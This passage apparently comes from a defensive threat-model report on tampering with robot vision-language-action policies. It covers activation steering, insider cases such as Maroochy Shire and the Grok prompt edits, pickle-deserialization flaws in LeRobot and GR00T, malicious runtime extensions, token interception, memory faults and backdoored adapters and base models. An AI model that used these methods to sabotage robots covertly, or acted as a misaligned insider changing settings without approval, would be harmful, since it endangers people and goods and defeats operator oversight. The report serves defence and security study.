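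The gains were also uneven. In Lei and colleagues' simulations, steering raised success on 12 of the 15 tasks, left one unchanged and made two slightly worse. Steering in a random direction left average success at 44.0%, almost the same as without steering. A simple steering vector, made by subtracting one average activation from another, raised it to 62.6%. Miao and colleagues also tried a simple vector, but it raised π0.5's success on LIBERO by only 4 points. The two tests used the same model family but differed in how far the policy had been trained, in the scenes and in how the researchers applied the vector.

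Reusing a steering vector in a new situation sometimes raised the robot's success rate and sometimes lowered it. Lei and colleagues fitted a vector for putting a bowl on a plate against an unfamiliar background. When they reused it with the objects rearranged, success rose from 62% to 86%. A vector fitted for picking up a can of soup among rearranged objects lowered success against a new background, from a normal average of 59.3% to 46%. They attribute the difference to why the robot failed in each scene. In both bowl scenes it grasped the bowl inaccurately, but it confused the soup with butter in one scene and with salad dressing in the other. Miao and colleagues likewise found that steering fitted on one task helped another more when the two tasks' failures were similar inside the network, though the correlation was moderate.

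### Steering a robot that navigates

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) steered policies that move a robot through a building according to instructions such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". Over five simulated episodes, steering toward "forward" and away from "turn" raised forward movements by 3.2% and cut left turns by 19.3%, but barely changed right turns. Steering toward "left" raised left turns by 7.8%. These effects are small, and five episodes are too few to show how reliable they are.

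Steering had a much stronger effect on whether a policy reasons before it acts than on the robot's path. One tested model, AwareVLN, already makes a simple choice on each call between writing out a short chain of reasoning and choosing a movement directly. It reasoned on 12% of calls with its usual camera and on 3% with the real robot's wide-angle camera. Steering could raise the rate to 100%, whereas a random vector did not raise it.

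On the real robot, success doubled from 37.2% to 74.4% in more than 40 trials. The robot first ran without steering, and the researchers steered it only after an operator saw it fail. When steering made the policy reason, 59.3% of failed runs recovered, but the experiment did not test how many would have recovered if given a second chance without steering. The result therefore does not show that a robot steered from the start would succeed twice as often.

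### What an attacker could expect

The most reliable effect in these experiments was stopping a robot from doing its task. Strong speed steering and replayed activations each cut simulated success to a few per cent, and replay did so in every VLA tested. But an adversary who controls the warehouse's server and only wants the arm to stop could switch the server off instead. The contractor's aim of causing occasional damage without raising suspicion is harder to achieve, because an arm that fails 98% of its picks would draw an engineer's attention within the hour.

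Finer control depended on finding a direction that fits the policy. Random changes had little or no effect in the four studies that tried them (Häon and colleagues, Grant and colleagues, Lei and colleagues, and Oliveira Makowski and colleagues). To steer a robot in a controlled way, an adversary with write access to activations therefore also needs information about how the policy represents its task. Knowing which open model the operator started from may not provide that information. Häon and colleagues left open how fine-tuning affects steering. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets makes a policy memorise particular episodes, while larger datasets favour features that apply across tasks. Two warehouses that start with the same model could therefore end up with policies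 that respond differently to the same vector.

The successful cases also mostly selected among behaviors the policy had already learned. The UR5 arm's training included low and slow demonstrations, the UR10e replayed a task it had already learned, and the robots in the success-steering work could already complete their tasks some of the time. This is some reassurance against an adversary who wants an unusual and precisely aimed motion, which none of these experiments produced. It is less reassuring where an ordinary motion does harm in the wrong place, such as placing a box over a carton of glassware instead of an empty one.

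The success rates in these papers also don't show how likely an attacker is to succeed. Raising π0.5's success rate from 44.4% to 66.2% means that about one more run in five succeeds. An adversary who needs only one damaging error in a thousand picks could succeed with a method far too unreliable to improve a robot, while one who needs the arm to crush a particular parcel on a particular day might fail even with a method that gains 40 points. Success rates also don't separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, since an arm that stops short and an arm that strikes a shelf count the same. None of these studies measured impact forces or damage to goods, or tested steering against the motion limits of a separate safety controller.

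Miao and colleagues warn that someone could build the same kind of steering operator to steer a policy toward failure, and that a steered policy is hard to distinguish from an unmodified one by its actions alone. They recommend that people running robots log any steering they apply and monitor the robot's output. The warning is plausible, but they did not try to make a policy fail or test whether an observer could detect the steering.

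The researchers could also run the robot repeatedly, label each run as a success or failure, and adjust the steering for each task before the final test, which an intruder could rarely do. But they were trying to improve the robot's performance, and none of them looked for the most harmful change they could make. Their results therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an adversary could do. The operator's own staff are the possible adversaries who come closest to having the researchers' advantages, because they can watch the robot work and run it again without arousing suspicion.

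## Insiders with legitimate access

Several groups can change the warehouse arm's policy as part of their ordinary work. The model's developers write the network's code and release new versions. The operator's engineers run the policy server and decide which adapter and settings it loads. The integrator, which combined the arm, cameras and server into one installation, controlled all of them during set-up and may keep a remote login for support. Maintenance contractors repair and update the equipment, sometimes at night with nobody else there.

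A developer could alter activations in every customer's robots through a single release, without logging in to any of them, but would not see the effect in a particular warehouse. An on-site engineer can see the effect but has access to only a few robot arms.

### Malice, coercion, stolen accounts and good intentions

In January 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice that separates malicious insiders from staff who are negligent or make mistakes, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*. Robot operators also face the risk that someone threatens an employee into making a change, or steals the employee's login and makes it themselves.

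CISA's *Insider Threat* recommends looking for people whose observable behaviour causes concern. This can work for a resentful engineer, but it works less well for coercion, because the victim may have a clean record and no grievance. Employers can better protect against coercion by ensuring that no one can alter the policy's activations alone, so threatening one person achieves less, and by giving staff someone they can tell about threats without risking their jobs. When an outside intruder uses a stolen account, its owner has done nothing suspicious, so the main protection is a login that requires a separate physical device as well as a password.

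Well-meant changes need to be handled differently. For example, an engineer may raise an activation-steering setting to clear a backlog before the morning shift. Background checks and stronger logins would not prevent this, but a quick approval process might, since people bypass slow ones. Severe punishment could lead other engineers to hide similar changes.

All four cases can produce the same log entry, such as a valid account changing a setting at 2 a.m. The operator should therefore restore the last approved version and preserve the log before trying to establish the motive.

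The insider may also be software. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that AI models, like human insiders, may pursue goals their organisation did not intend. If a robotics team lets a coding agent edit the policy server's settings, it should require the same approval for the agent's changes as for an employee's.

### Steering features left in place

A team that steers its robots for research or tuning needs software that loads a steering vector and applies it on every call. If the team leaves this feature on the live server, anyone who can edit its settings can write to the policy's activations.

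Insiders don't have to install anything that an inspection of the server might find, because the approved program repeats the change to the activations on every call. The team's tuning work also leaves behind vectors that fit its policy, and an outsider would struggle to obtain them.

The simplest remedy is to remove the feature from the production version. A team that relies on steering can instead build one tested vector into each release, so that changing the vector requires a new release. Either way, engineers can no longer adjust a robot on site in minutes.

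In two public cases, neither involving activations, insiders misused or bypassed controls over running systems. A former contractor sent radio commands to sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, and, according to xAI, its employees edited a chatbot's written instructions.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations, each with a small computer that exchanged radio messages with a control centre. Vitek Boden had supervised their installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 and applied for a job with the council, which turned him down in January 2000. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss describe him as an insider who never worked for the organisation he attacked.

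Boden no longer had permission to use the system, but he had a pumping-station computer and a two-way radio belonging to Hunter Watertech, and a laptop with the company's configuration software. From his car, he sent messages that appeared to come from a genuine station. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms did not reach the control centre. In March, a station overflowed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

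The engineers first blamed the installation, but the faults continued after they reinstalled the software and checked the system. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system kept no log until Hunter Watertech installed one in early February, and the company's engineers confirmed human interference only on 16 March. Crawford (2006), in *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, cites the utility's operations coordinator, who said that an engineer changing settings at pumping stations late one night saw someone else changing them back for about half an hour.

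Accounts of Boden's arrest on 23 April differ, but the evidence better supports the version in which people were already looking for him. Crawford reports that private investigators watched the roads for his car and alerted the police, and the detailed account in Abrams and Weiss says he was already under surveillance. Abrams and Weiss open, however, with the well-known version, in which a policeman happened to stop him for a traffic offence.

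According to the court record in Queensland Judgments, a jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, including 26 of using a restricted computer without consent and with intent to cause harm. He was sentenced to two years in prison. An appeal court set aside six convictions but left the sentence unchanged. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the incident cost the council A$176,000 and Hunter Watertech more than A$500,000, and that faults did not return to their normal level until October.

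Crawford reports that the utility afterwards spent at least A$75,000 replacing every lock at its pumping stations, tightened its control of keys and added auditing. Neither new locks alone nor closing Boden's accounts would have stopped the radio commands, because the system had no security defences and treated messages from the stolen equipment as genuine. Checking returned equipment when he resigned, or requiring each device to prove its identity, might have helped. Abrams and Weiss also fault the service contract, which apparently imposed no security duties on the contractor or its staff.

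### Grok's system prompt, 2025

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator supplies with every conversation. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI let them read the prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. The company reversed it after users complained.

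The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, video games and a dog show. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of the prompt by someone who had circumvented the company's review process. xAI did not name the person, give a motive or explain how they had avoided review, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was malicious or a botched attempt to help.

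Users noticed the change within a day because it was clumsy. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told Newsday (2025) that someone seemed to have programmed the answer in and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. A change that affected only a few relevant conversations might have lasted much longer. An attack by the warehouse contractor, who wants occasional damage, would be more like the Maroochy case, in which engineers spent weeks looking for ordinary faults.

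xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The published record proved incomplete within two months. In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, which xAI blamed on an update that had brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI did not describe this update as unauthorised. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that instructions xAI blamed were missing from the published history, which staff updated by hand. He recommended that the record update itself whenever a new prompt goes live.

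A complete record of prompts would cover only one way to change a chatbot. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected additional fine-tuning or adjustments to the output probabilities, which is possible but unproven. A robotics company that logs only instructions would likewise miss changes to adapters and steering settings.

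### Safeguards and their cost to a small team

*Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which describes the security Anthropic introduced in May 2025, lists more than 100 controls. These include two-person approval for access to model weights, stricter change management, and a list of approved programs, the only ones staff computers may run. On a policy server, such a list would block an unapproved program but would not stop an insider from changing a setting in an approved one.

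For a robotics team of perhaps five engineers, the main safeguards compare as follows.

| Safeguard | What it prevents or reveals | What can get past it | Cost to a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated duties: different people write changes, install them and manage the logs | One person altering the policy and hiding the evidence | Collusion, or one account with every permission | Training a second person to run the server, or paying an outside firm |
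| Two-person approval | A change by one malicious, coerced or hasty person, or through one stolen account | An approver who does not understand the change | Reviewers' time, and delays at night |
| Signed configuration changes: the server accepts only settings with a valid digital signature | Edits made directly on the server | A bad change that someone signs, or altered checking software | Initial set-up, and safe storage and replacement of keys |
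| Logs the insider cannot edit | Attempts to hide a change afterwards | Changes made outside the logged route | A separate account or machine, and someone to read the logs |
| Prompt removal of access | Use of old logins and equipment by former staff and contractors | Current staff, and equipment missing from the inventory | An up-to-date list, and perhaps an hour for each departure |

Of these controls, two-person approval adds the most daily work. If a team makes ten changes a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviews take two and a half hours a week. One person should still be able to stop a robot or return it to the last approved version without a second approval, since waiting for a colleague could prolong the danger.

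Approval also works less well for steering than for prompts. A reviewer can read an instruction to ignore certain sources and object to it, but a steering vector is a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers whose meaning the reviewer can't see. The reviewer has to judge the vector by where it came from and how the robot performs with it. If a vector causes one damaging error in a thousand picks, a test of 100 picks has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 3,000 picks, which is a lot of robot time for one change.

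Logging takes fewer resources. A policy that starts a new action chunk every half second makes 172,800 calls a day. If the server records the software version, adapter and steering setting for each call in 200 bytes, one robot arm produces about 35 megabytes of logs a day. The server should send these records immediately to a system that its administrators cannot edit. An administrator who alters the logging software can still falsify new entries, but not those already sent.

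Removing access also takes little effort, but it has to cover contractors, and the operator may not hear when they leave. The service contract can require their employer to report departures the same day and account for all equipment. CISA's revised guide to insider threats adds material on artificial intelligence, access control and involuntary departures, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). MeriTalk reports that CISA also recommends a threat management team with varied expertise. In a firm of five engineers, the team might consist of a manager, one engineer and an outside employment lawyer.

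These measures have limits even at a large AI company. The version of Anthropic's policy quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* covered basic insider risk at this security level but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. A small robotics firm is unlikely to do better, so it should assume that a capable insider could take over the policy server. If it can separate only one pair of duties, it should ensure that whoever administers that server does not have the safety controller's credentials.

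## Compromised inference servers, runtimes and hardware

If a policy server's software has a serious flaw, an outsider can gain the same powers as the staff who run it. Researchers have disclosed such flaws in two packages for running robot policies, Hugging Face's LeRobot and NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T. Both flaws let anyone who could send data to the vulnerable program over the network run their own code on the machine without logging in.

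### LeRobot

Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* describes a set-up for LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, that is much like the warehouse's. A policy server does the computing, and a client program runs on the robot's computer. The server starts without a policy. The client specifies which one to load, then sends camera images and receives action chunks.

The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25874, is in how both programs read the data they receive. To send an image over a network, one program turns it into a string of bytes and the other rebuilds it, a step called deserialization. LeRobot used pickle, a Python format that can carry data as well as instructions that run during deserialization. Neither program checked who had sent the data. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker who can reach the server or the client over the network can therefore run any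 code on it.

MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists versions through 0.5.1 as affected and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. That score applies to an attacker who can already reach the server. In Hugging Face's examples, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. The warehouse can't use that setting because its server and its arm are separate computers. Unless a firewall admits only the arm's computer, an infected office laptop on the same network could reach the server.

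Such an intruder would have the contractor's powers over every arm that shares the server. The flaw in the client is arguably worse, because the client passes commands to the arm. An attacker who controls the arm's computer can ignore the policy, and a monitor on the server would detect nothing wrong. Neither position gives access to a safety controller that has its own hardware and credentials.

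The Hacker News reports that a researcher known as chenpinji told the LeRobot team about the flaw in December 2025. In January the team acknowledged the risk and replied that this part of the code was experimental and needed almost complete rewriting. Valentin Lobstein of the security firm VulnCheck found the same flaw independently, and it was still unpatched in April 2026, after he had published the details. Steven Palma, the project's tech lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a research and prototyping tool, and promised closer attention to security as companies began to deploy it. Lobstein pointed out that Hugging Face had itself created Safetensors, a safer format, because pickle is dangerous for machine-learning data.

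The team planned to include a fix in version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026. Hugging Face's announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this one. Nine days after the release, OSV's database of open-source flaws still listed no fixed version in its entry, *CVE-2026-25874* (2026). The release may well contain the fix, but neither source confirms it, so operators should check the code before relying on the upgrade.

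### Isaac GR00T and the shared cause

The GR00T flaw is older and more clearly resolved, since NVIDIA has issued an update. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), also known as ZDI-25-847, credits Peter Girnus, who reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025. The advisory became public that August. The attacker's code would run as root, the account with full control of the machine. The advisory lists no version numbers, so operators have to treat any copy without the update as vulnerable.

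Both packages trusted all data they received over the network. This is understandable in a laboratory where one researcher controls the server, the robot and the connection between them. But in a warehouse, the same network may also carry traffic from scanners, office computers and a supplier's remote-support connection.

A server needs both a message format that can hold only data and a way to make each machine prove its identity. The format stops messages from running code, but without authentication a stranger could still send false images. Authentication keeps strangers out, but if the server still uses pickle, an attacker who takes over one robot's computer can take over the server too. LeRobot has also had a flaw that involved only missing authentication. GCVE's *GHSA-472G-659M-76XF* (2025) reports that the flaw affected versions up to 0.3.3, that only someone on the local network could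 exploit it, and that the developers did not respond to an early warning.

### General model servers

A VLA that outputs action tokens can run on software written for language models, which has also had serious flaws. One affected vLLM, a popular open-source server, from version 0.8.3 until its developers fixed the flaw in 0.14.1. According to NVD, an invalid image could make the server leak information about its memory. An attacker could combine this with a second flaw, in the image-decoding software, to run code. Red Hat listed several of its AI products as affected because they include vLLM, so an operator could have had the vulnerable software without installing vLLM directly.

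NVIDIA has released patches for six flaws with 2026 identifiers in its Triton Inference Server, which runs many kinds of models. Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* rates the most severe at 9.8 out of 10. Some let an attacker bypass authentication, and several could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges.

The vLLM and Triton flaws did not come from pickle, so replacing that unsafe format would not have prevented them. A warehouse that moves from research software to a mature server still has to install updates. Updating a robot's server takes longer because a new version can slightly change the timing or output, and engineers want to test it before the arm runs again. Restricting which machines can connect to the server protects it during that delay.

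### Disclosed flaws and known attacks

A publicly disclosed flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. CISA's April 2026 assessment of the LeRobot flaw, included in MITRE's record, rated exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a public demonstration existed but the agency had no evidence of real attacks. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the exploit and gain total control. *Hugging Face LeRobot Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks the platform's flaws, lists none that appear in CISA's catalogue of flaws attackers are known to have used.

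This is only moderately reassuring, because a flaw enters the catalogue after somebody notices an attack and reports it. A small laboratory whose robot arm misbehaves for an afternoon may not notice the attack or report it.

Other robots have had flaws that let an attacker take control without attacking a policy server. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme took over a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid from Bluetooth range, with no password. Unitree has since released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. The same article reports that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog from Ghost Robotics, could open its control page without logging in and drive it. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix.

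The article also reports on a database of robot flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched on 2 December 2026. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, an attacker could use 897 over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (50%), compared with 90% of those in AI software. The database covers only flaws that researchers looked for and published, so its counts are a poor guide to how often attackers use each route. The fix rates suggest that robot operators should expect flaws to stay unpatched for longer than chatbot operators should.

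As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an attacker altering the activations of a working robot's policy. The known cases are experiments that researchers ran on their own robots. One likely reason is that an intruder who controls a robot's computer can command the motors directly, as Laflamme's attack would have allowed. Another is that few operators record activations, so a victim could mistake tampering for an ordinary fault. The lack of public cases therefore points more to attackers having had easier options than to their being unable to alter activations.

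### Three narrower positions

Researchers have also studied adversaries with less access than someone who controls the whole policy server: a malicious component inside the runtime, an interceptor on the link between the two halves of a split policy, and a person with physical access to the computer running the policy. The table shows each one in the warehouse, with the server intruder for comparison.

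| Adversary | Place in the warehouse | What they can change | What they cannot reach from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who controls the policy server | The server, by way of the building's network | Images, weights, activations and action chunks for every arm the server runs | The PLC and the safety controller, if these have separate credentials |
| Author of a malicious runtime component | Inside the software that executes the policy | Activations wherever the runtime lets the component in, and anything else the policy software's account may change | Files and machines closed to that account |
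| Interceptor on the link | The cable between the server and the arm | Images and action chunks today; activations only if the operator splits the policy | The computation at either end |
| Person with physical access | The server's cabinet, or the arm's if the policy ran on board | Values in memory, with little control over the result | Other computers, unless they can get to those too |

### A malicious component inside the runtime

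Runtimes such as PyTorch, TensorRT and ONNX Runtime accept extensions from outside developers because no runtime can support every maker's chips. These extensions work directly on the memory that holds the network's values, since copying the values somewhere safer would slow the computation. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *(A)iSpy* that the needs for chip support and speed have put outside code in a privileged position that operators rarely inspect.

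In their threat model, the victim installs a malicious extension from a public package collection, perhaps because it promises to make the model run faster. The attacker could also compromise an extension that people already use. The extension runs with an ordinary user's permissions. The attacker knows the runtime's public code but nothing about the victim's model until the extension is running. The assumption that people install such packages is realistic, since attackers have already compromised XZ Utils, a compression tool, and LiteLLM, a package for working with language models, which many developers installed without examining them.

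How much of a network's computation an extension can access depends on the runtime. Rahaman and colleagues found the widest access in ONNX Runtime during training. PyTorch gives access through hooks, which are functions attached to chosen points in a network. A TensorRT extension officially receives only the inputs of its own operation, so in a warehouse that runs a compiled TensorRT policy, it would have access to a small part of the computation.

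That limit describes the interface but does not confine the extension's code. Rahaman and colleagues limited their own component to reading and writing the neural network's values, but they note that a compromised extension could also open network connections or start other programs. If the warehouse's policy software is allowed to send action chunks to the arm, an extension running under the same account could probably send them too. This adversary is limited to altering activations only if the operator isolates the extension from the rest of the software, which slows the system.

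The main experiments concern training. An accomplice added one altered image to the training data, which helped the malicious extension make image classifiers learn a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The backdoor worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections. In other tests, the extension hid the victim's secret training settings in the finished model's weights or answers, and the accomplice recovered them without error in all 19 combinations of model and data.

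Rahaman and colleagues also built a TensorRT version and altered the outputs of a clean model while it was running, which is closer to the warehouse's situation. They treat this as a secondary result, and they tested no robots. Their work is good evidence that an extension can gain the access needed to write to activations, but it doesn't show how well an attacker could then control a robot arm. The training result matters to an operator who fine-tunes its own policy, because a backdoor learned in training stays in the weights after the operator removes the extension. A checksum made when training ends won't reveal the backdoor, because it is computed from the already corrupted file.

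Five malware scanners did not flag the component, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to a lack of public detection rules for this kind of program. A digital signature did not help either, because it identifies who published a package but does not show what the package does to the numbers that pass through it. New scanner rules would catch known components. An operator can do more by keeping a list of every extension on the server, removing those the policy does not need and fixing the versions of the rest. Before adopting a new extension, engineers can run recorded images through the policy with and without it and compare the actions, allowing for small rounding differences. This test would expose an extension that alters every call but could miss one that rarely acts, so it is worth repeating after installation.

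### An interceptor on a split policy's link

In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker on the link between the two halves of a split model. A small device runs the vision encoder and sends the resulting tokens to a server, which runs the language model. In the arrangement described earlier, by contrast, the robot runs only the action expert.

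The attacker can intercept the tokens and replace some of them, but has no access to the model at either end. They want only to make the model's answers worse, and they leave the text alone because changes to it are easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues altered 10% of the vision tokens in tests of six vision-language models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of questions about images.

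In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 88.39% to 0.08%. The same attack on the same questions barely affected a 38-billion-parameter InternVL model, which went from 86.99% to 86.22%, although InternVL lost almost 23 percentage points on another set. A finding about one backbone is therefore weak evidence about a robot built on a different one.

The Qwen result is also stronger evidence of disruption than of control. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing would have scored far above 0.08%, and the altered tokens probably stopped the model from giving usable answers at all. A robot disrupted in the same way might stop or move senselessly, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. They also did not try to make a model give a particular wrong answer, which would be closer to making a robot arm put a box in a particular wrong place.

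The usual defence is an encrypted connection on which each side proves its identity and rejects messages altered in transit. TLS, the protocol that protects websites, does this when both sides have certificates, but the LeRobot programs lacked TLS. Such a connection would stop the interceptor whom Zhang and colleagues describe, but not an intruder on the server.

No activations travel along the warehouse arm's cable today, so an interceptor there could change only images or action chunks. Splitting the policy as Zhang and colleagues do would send activations over the cable, but the actions would still come back over it. Anyone who could alter the activations could probably alter the actions too, so an interceptor would have little reason to touch the activations, unlike in a split that puts the action expert on the robot. An authenticated connection protects images, activations and actions,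 so the operator does not have to guess which of them an interceptor would alter.

### Physical access to the computer

In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who can open the robot's computer but has no account on it. They induced faults in the memory of a Jetson board running a small VLA, which made a real robot arm move erratically and, in one filmed episode, lunge toward a person's hand. Most attempts had no dangerous effect, and the researchers did not choose the resulting motions. Jetson Orin and Thor computers encrypt their memory by default, which stops an attacker from reading the data. But they do not check the data's integrity, so they decrypt damaged data into meaningless numbers and continue computing with them.

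The faults could affect weights as well as activations, and the two need different defences. Horvath and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the weights in memory with trusted values, which would reveal damage that lasts until the next restart but miss an activation that was wrong for a single call. To catch such activations, they suggest performing important operations twice and comparing the results, which takes extra computing time. They also propose shielding the memory and fitting sensors that reset the computer when they detect interference. Error-correcting memory, which repairs small errors automatically, would help but could not repair every cluster of errors. The researchers notified NVIDIA in October 2026, and the company acknowledged the report ten days later.

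The warehouse arm's policy runs on the server, so the arm's own cabinet contains no activations. Someone left alone with the arm for a few minutes could damage it in simpler ways, but they would have to open the server to carry out this attack. The experiments covered only small Jetson computers, so they do not show how a workstation with a separate graphics card would respond. Robots that carry their own computers are more exposed, especially mobile ones that spend the night in a corridor or a customer's building. A locked enclosure and a switch that records each opening are cheap protection for these robots. If an arm makes one violent movement and then works normally again, a recorded opening gives engineers a reason to suspect tampering.

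## Malicious adapters and shared steering files

The operator downloads a malicious adapter and loads it, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the policy server or open its case. The server then applies the attacker's numbers on every call, including after a restart, until the operator removes them. One objection to this kind of threat model is that an intruder on the server has easier options than altering activations. That objection doesn't apply if the file holds only numbers, because the attacker has no other access to the server.

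People already share such files widely for language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public collections such as Hugging Face hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and that users often deploy them after no more than a quick trial.

### How a LoRA adapter changes a layer

A LoRA adapter in effect turns a layer's weights *W* into *W* + *BA*. Matrix *A* reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, and *B* turns those numbers into a change in the output. The count of numbers in between is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, *A* is a single row *a*, *B* is a single column *b*, and the layer computes

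*Wx* + *b*(*a* · *x*).

The part in brackets is one number, which measures how strongly the input *x* matches the pattern *a*. The adapter adds the direction *b*, scaled by that match. Suppose *a* is (1, 0) and *b* is (0, 2). For the input (0, 5), the match is 0, so the adapter adds nothing. For (3, 5), the match is 3, so it adds (0, 6).

A steering vector adds the same amount for every input. A rank-1 adapter is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, and a rank-16 adapter holds 16 of these vectors for each matrix it changes. In one of Lelle's models, which had 28 layers, the adapter changed 196 matrices.

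Within one layer, the added amount grows only in proportion to the match, so a single pair works poorly as a switch. But the nonlinear steps between layers can suppress a weak match and amplify a strong one. Ordinary training uses this, for example, to change how an arm grips when a certain kind of carton is in view. An attacker can use it to make a backdoor respond only to its trigger.

If the operator merges the adapter into the base model, the weights file stores *W* + *BA* as a single matrix, and a checksum made after the merge will match the altered weights. An operator who keeps the original base model can subtract it from the merged model to recover the change.

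### Backdoors in robot models

In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested backdoored adapters in a robot's control software. A user typed an instruction, a language model turned it into a movement command, and ROS 2, a common system for passing messages between a robot's programs, delivered the command to the controls. The attacker supplied the adapter but had no access to the prompts, ROS 2 or the network. They tested four language models, in a simple simulator and on a real robot car.

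When the trigger was present, the robot turned left about 83% of the time, although the user had asked for a different movement. Without the trigger, it still responded in under a second and carried out more than 93% of instructions correctly. The software had been close to 100% accurate before the attack, so an operator with good records of its earlier performance might have noticed the drop. The averages combine results from the simulator and the car, so they don't show whether the attack worked equally well on both.

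A second kind of backdoor changed only the model's intermediate wording. It mostly failed because the software then queried the model for the final command, and the model output the one the user wanted. Trinh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they edited the written reasoning of a VLA, whose actions depend directly on that text. Whether a corrupted intermediate step changes the robot's actions seems to depend on how the designers connected the steps.

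Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried a defence in which a second language model compares each command with the user's instruction and blocks it if they don't match. This cut the attack's success rate to about 20% with little effect on ordinary instructions, but raised the response time to 8 or 9 seconds. An arm that starts a new action chunk every half second could not wait that long for each one. The comparison would also be harder for a VLA, because it is less obvious whether 50 sets of joint positions contradict "put the blue box in the carton" than whether a command to turn left contradicts an instruction to go forward.

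These models chose among a few movements, so the study is weaker evidence about a VLA that outputs continuous motion. The closest evidence for VLAs concerns the base model rather than an adapter. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Inject Once Survive Later*, the attacker publishes a backdoored base VLA, and the user then fine-tunes it on clean data that the attacker never sees. This fine-tuning largely removed the backdoor planted by an earlier method, but the new method, INFUSE, exploits the fact that fine-tuning leaves much of a VLA nearly unchanged.

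| Model after clean fine-tuning | Where | Attack success, INFUSE | Attack success, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulation, LIBERO | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | Simulation, LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA | Simulation, SimplerEnv | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Real Franka arm, three tabletop tasks | 79.8% | 36.6% |

These percentages need some unpacking. Zhou and colleagues computed attack success as

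(1 − *s*ₜ/*n*ₜ) · (*s*/*n*), capped at 100%,

where *s* is how often the backdoored robot completes its task without the trigger, *s*ₜ how often it does so with the trigger in view, and *n* and *n*ₜ are the same rates for an unaltered model. In the task of knocking over an object, the real arm's rates were 44% and 8%, against 46% and 45% for the unaltered model. The formula gives (1 − 8/45) · (44/46), or about 79%.

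Averaged over the three tasks, the real arm succeeded in only 28.3% of runs without the trigger and about 5% with it, so the trigger turned roughly 23 runs in 100 from success to failure. The 79.8% is a share of the few successes without the trigger. The measure also counts any failure, so it does not show that the arm made the motion the attacker had trained. The evidence that a backdoor can survive a user's own training is strong in simulation and reasonable on the real arm, but the evidence that an attacker can choose the resulting behavior is much weaker.

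Three defences did little to stop the attack in simulation. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them left attack success at 87% or more, and resetting up to a fifth of the model's components left it at 90.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for components that change unusually little during fine-tuning, but did not test this.

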